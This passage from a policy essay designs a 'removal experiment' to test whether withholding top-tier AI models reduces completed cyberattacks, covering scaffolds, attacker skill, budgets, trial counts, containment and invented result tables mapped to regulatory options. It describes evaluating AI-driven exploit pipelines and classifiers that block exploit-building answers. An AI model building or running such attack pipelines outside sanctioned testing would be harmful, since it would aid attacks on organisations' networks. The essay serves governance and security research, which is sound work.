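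The members' own remedies have drawbacks too. Several offer stronger models to vetted cybersecurity professionals, and the Forum warns that small organisations may lack the staff to pass the vetting. It is also hard to tell whom to trust, because applicants can fake credentials, people change jobs, and attackers sometimes work for legitimate companies.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, offers a stricter way to organise such evidence. It describes how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones, identifies the ways the model might cause harm, chooses test tasks to represent them, and links each result to the claim it supports. A regulator who wants to restrict a tier needs an argument of the same form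 about different models. The regulator has to show that everything left on the market lacks the capability, including the published models and the people who might use them. This is a much larger claim, and the next model release could make it false.

### The experiment nobody has published

None of the published tests shows how many fewer attacks succeed when attackers lose the top tier. Fort makes a start by comparing outcomes in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, which counts three publicly catalogued FreeBSD flaws credited to Anthropic and three to AISLE in the same release cycle. But neither count includes a working attack, the two companies may have spent very different sums, and either may have found more flaws that it hasn't disclosed. The equal counts are also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with one company's true discovery rate being about seven times the other's.

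The better test is a removal experiment. Testers run the same pipeline with and without the top tier, at the same budget, and count how often each version achieves a stated outcome. A suitable outcome might be stealing a marked file from a simulated company network within two weeks while a security team is watching.

Both groups should be free to plan from scratch. If testers replace Mythos Preview with a weaker model and keep everything else, they will exaggerate the effect of a restriction, because real attackers would change the rest of their setup too. For example, they might mix models, since Semgrep found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus had opposite strengths on its two whole-file tests. Semgrep also got consistently better results when conventional software picked out promising code before a model looked at it.

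The analysis has to remove every model in the tier. Removing only Mythos Preview and leaving an equally strong rival would measure the importance of one company.

Equal budgets matter because models differ so much in price. In Semgrep's August comparison, Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% of the flaws for $22.23 a run, and GPT-5.6 Luna found 34.5% for $3.35. One Opus 5 run costs as much as six Luna runs, with money left over, and those six together might find more flaws. For longer attacks, at the prices AISI paid, $1,000 would buy 11 full attempts with Opus 4.6 and 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The security team is there partly for realism, since most organisations would notice an intruder on their network long before the 840th attempt.

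If testers used only one scaffold, that choice could decide the result. ExploitBench ran all its models in an identical scaffold, which isolates the model, while ExploitGym ran each model in the scaffold its developer recommends, which is closer to real use. A removal experiment needs both kinds of test, plus a scaffold built specially for the substitutes. In Fort's kernel scanner, GPT-5.4-nano could spot an old kernel flaw but could not reliably format its answers, so Fort had to write a surprising amount of code just to read them. In a scaffold without that code, the model would have appeared unable to find the flaw.

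Human expertise is the other large variable. Axios reported that even companies with Mythos-class models still needed experienced researchers. Expert help might make up for most of a weaker model's failings, or it might add even more to a strong model. Published tests can't settle which, so the experiment should test models working alone, with novices and with specialists. It would be similar to what the Frontier Model Forum calls a controlled trial, which usually compares people who have AI with people who have a search engine. Here the comparison group would have every model outside the top tier.

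Testers should not count partial credit, because an attacker can't use an incomplete exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without completing one full exploit. Testers should also record how often the first attempt works. As Cheng and colleagues point out, an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so its reliability is often critical.

Finally, the testers should run a defensive version of the experiment in parallel, scored by the number of flaws that software maintainers accept as real and fix. Fort already treats maintainers' acceptance as the measure that matters for AISLE. Without the defensive version, the testers could find that a restriction prevents attacks but not notice that it prevents even more repairs.

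### How large it would have to be

The attack version has 18 combinations, because it tests three scaffolds at three levels of skill, each with and without the top tier. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 30%, testers need about 40 trials of each combination, or 720 in total. AISI's ten attempts per model are too few for that. Smaller differences require many more trials, with more than 400 per combination needed to distinguish a 10% success rate from 5%.

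Suppose each trial has a $1,000 model budget, and two-thirds of the trials also use 20 hours of a person's time at $100 an hour. The models would cost $720,000 and the people $960,000, about $1.7 million in total, not counting the networks and the security team. That is a lot for an academic group but less than 2% of the usage credits Anthropic offered with Project Glasswing. A cheaper version could start with the 240 trials that involve no people and use the results to decide where human trials are worth funding.

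The testers would also be building the most capable attack pipeline they could, so they would need an isolated facility and targets they own. After the break-in at Hugging Face, containment has to be a serious part of the design. Testers could publish the number of completed attacks without describing how any of them worked.

### Which results would favour which target

Suppose that part of the experiment produced these invented results, each out of 40 trials.

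| Attacker | Completed attacks with the top tier | Completed attacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, basic scaffold | 20 | 1 |
| Novice, good scaffold | 24 | 6 |
| Specialist, basic scaffold | 26 | 14 |
| Specialist, good scaffold | 30 | 26 |

Overall, withholding the top tier cuts completed attacks from 100 to 47, but the effect varies widely by attacker. It stops 95% of successful attacks by novices with a basic scaffold, while for specialists with a good scaffold the difference is small enough to be chance. This result would be a strong reason to restrict the tier if the concern is ordinary crime, but a poor one for concerns about foreign intelligence services.

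To compare the tier with other targets, testers would repeat some trials with something else removed. They might keep the top tier but block its answers about building exploits, or let everyone use every model against a network whose owners have installed all available patches. The table lists the main patterns to look for.

| Result | Target it favours |
|---|---|
| Attacks fall sharply without the top tier, for every scaffold, skill level and budget | the model tier |
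| Attacks fall sharply only for novices | the tier, with vetted access for professionals, if crime is the main concern |
| Blocking only exploit construction works nearly as well | that step, through classifiers like those on Fable 5 |
| Attacks fall with a basic scaffold but recover with a good one | commercial attack systems while good scaffolds are scarce, then patching |
| Attacks fall now, but each new open-weight model recovers part of the loss | release of new weights, and the large chip clusters that train them |
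| Attacks hardly fall, or defenders lose more repairs than attackers lose attacks | patching, and replacing old passwords and keys |

Even a sharp fall in attacks would establish only that the tier matters. The regulator would still have to check that someone can withhold access to it, because an experiment on a closed network can't show whether a banned customer will find a reseller. A small fall is more decisive, because a control that does little when testers enforce it perfectly will not do more in practice.

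The result may also go out of date quickly. A regulator could rerun the trials without the top tier whenever a stronger open-weight model or scaffold appears, and announce beforehand what would end the restriction. It might commit to lifting the control once attackers without the top tier complete at least 80% as many attacks as those with it. The exact figure is a matter of judgement, but publishing one would let a company under an order like the one of June 12 know what would end it. The regulator should also set a date on which the control lapses if nobody has rerun the trials. How much defenders could repair before then would depend mostly on how fast they install patches, as the patching-delay example showed.
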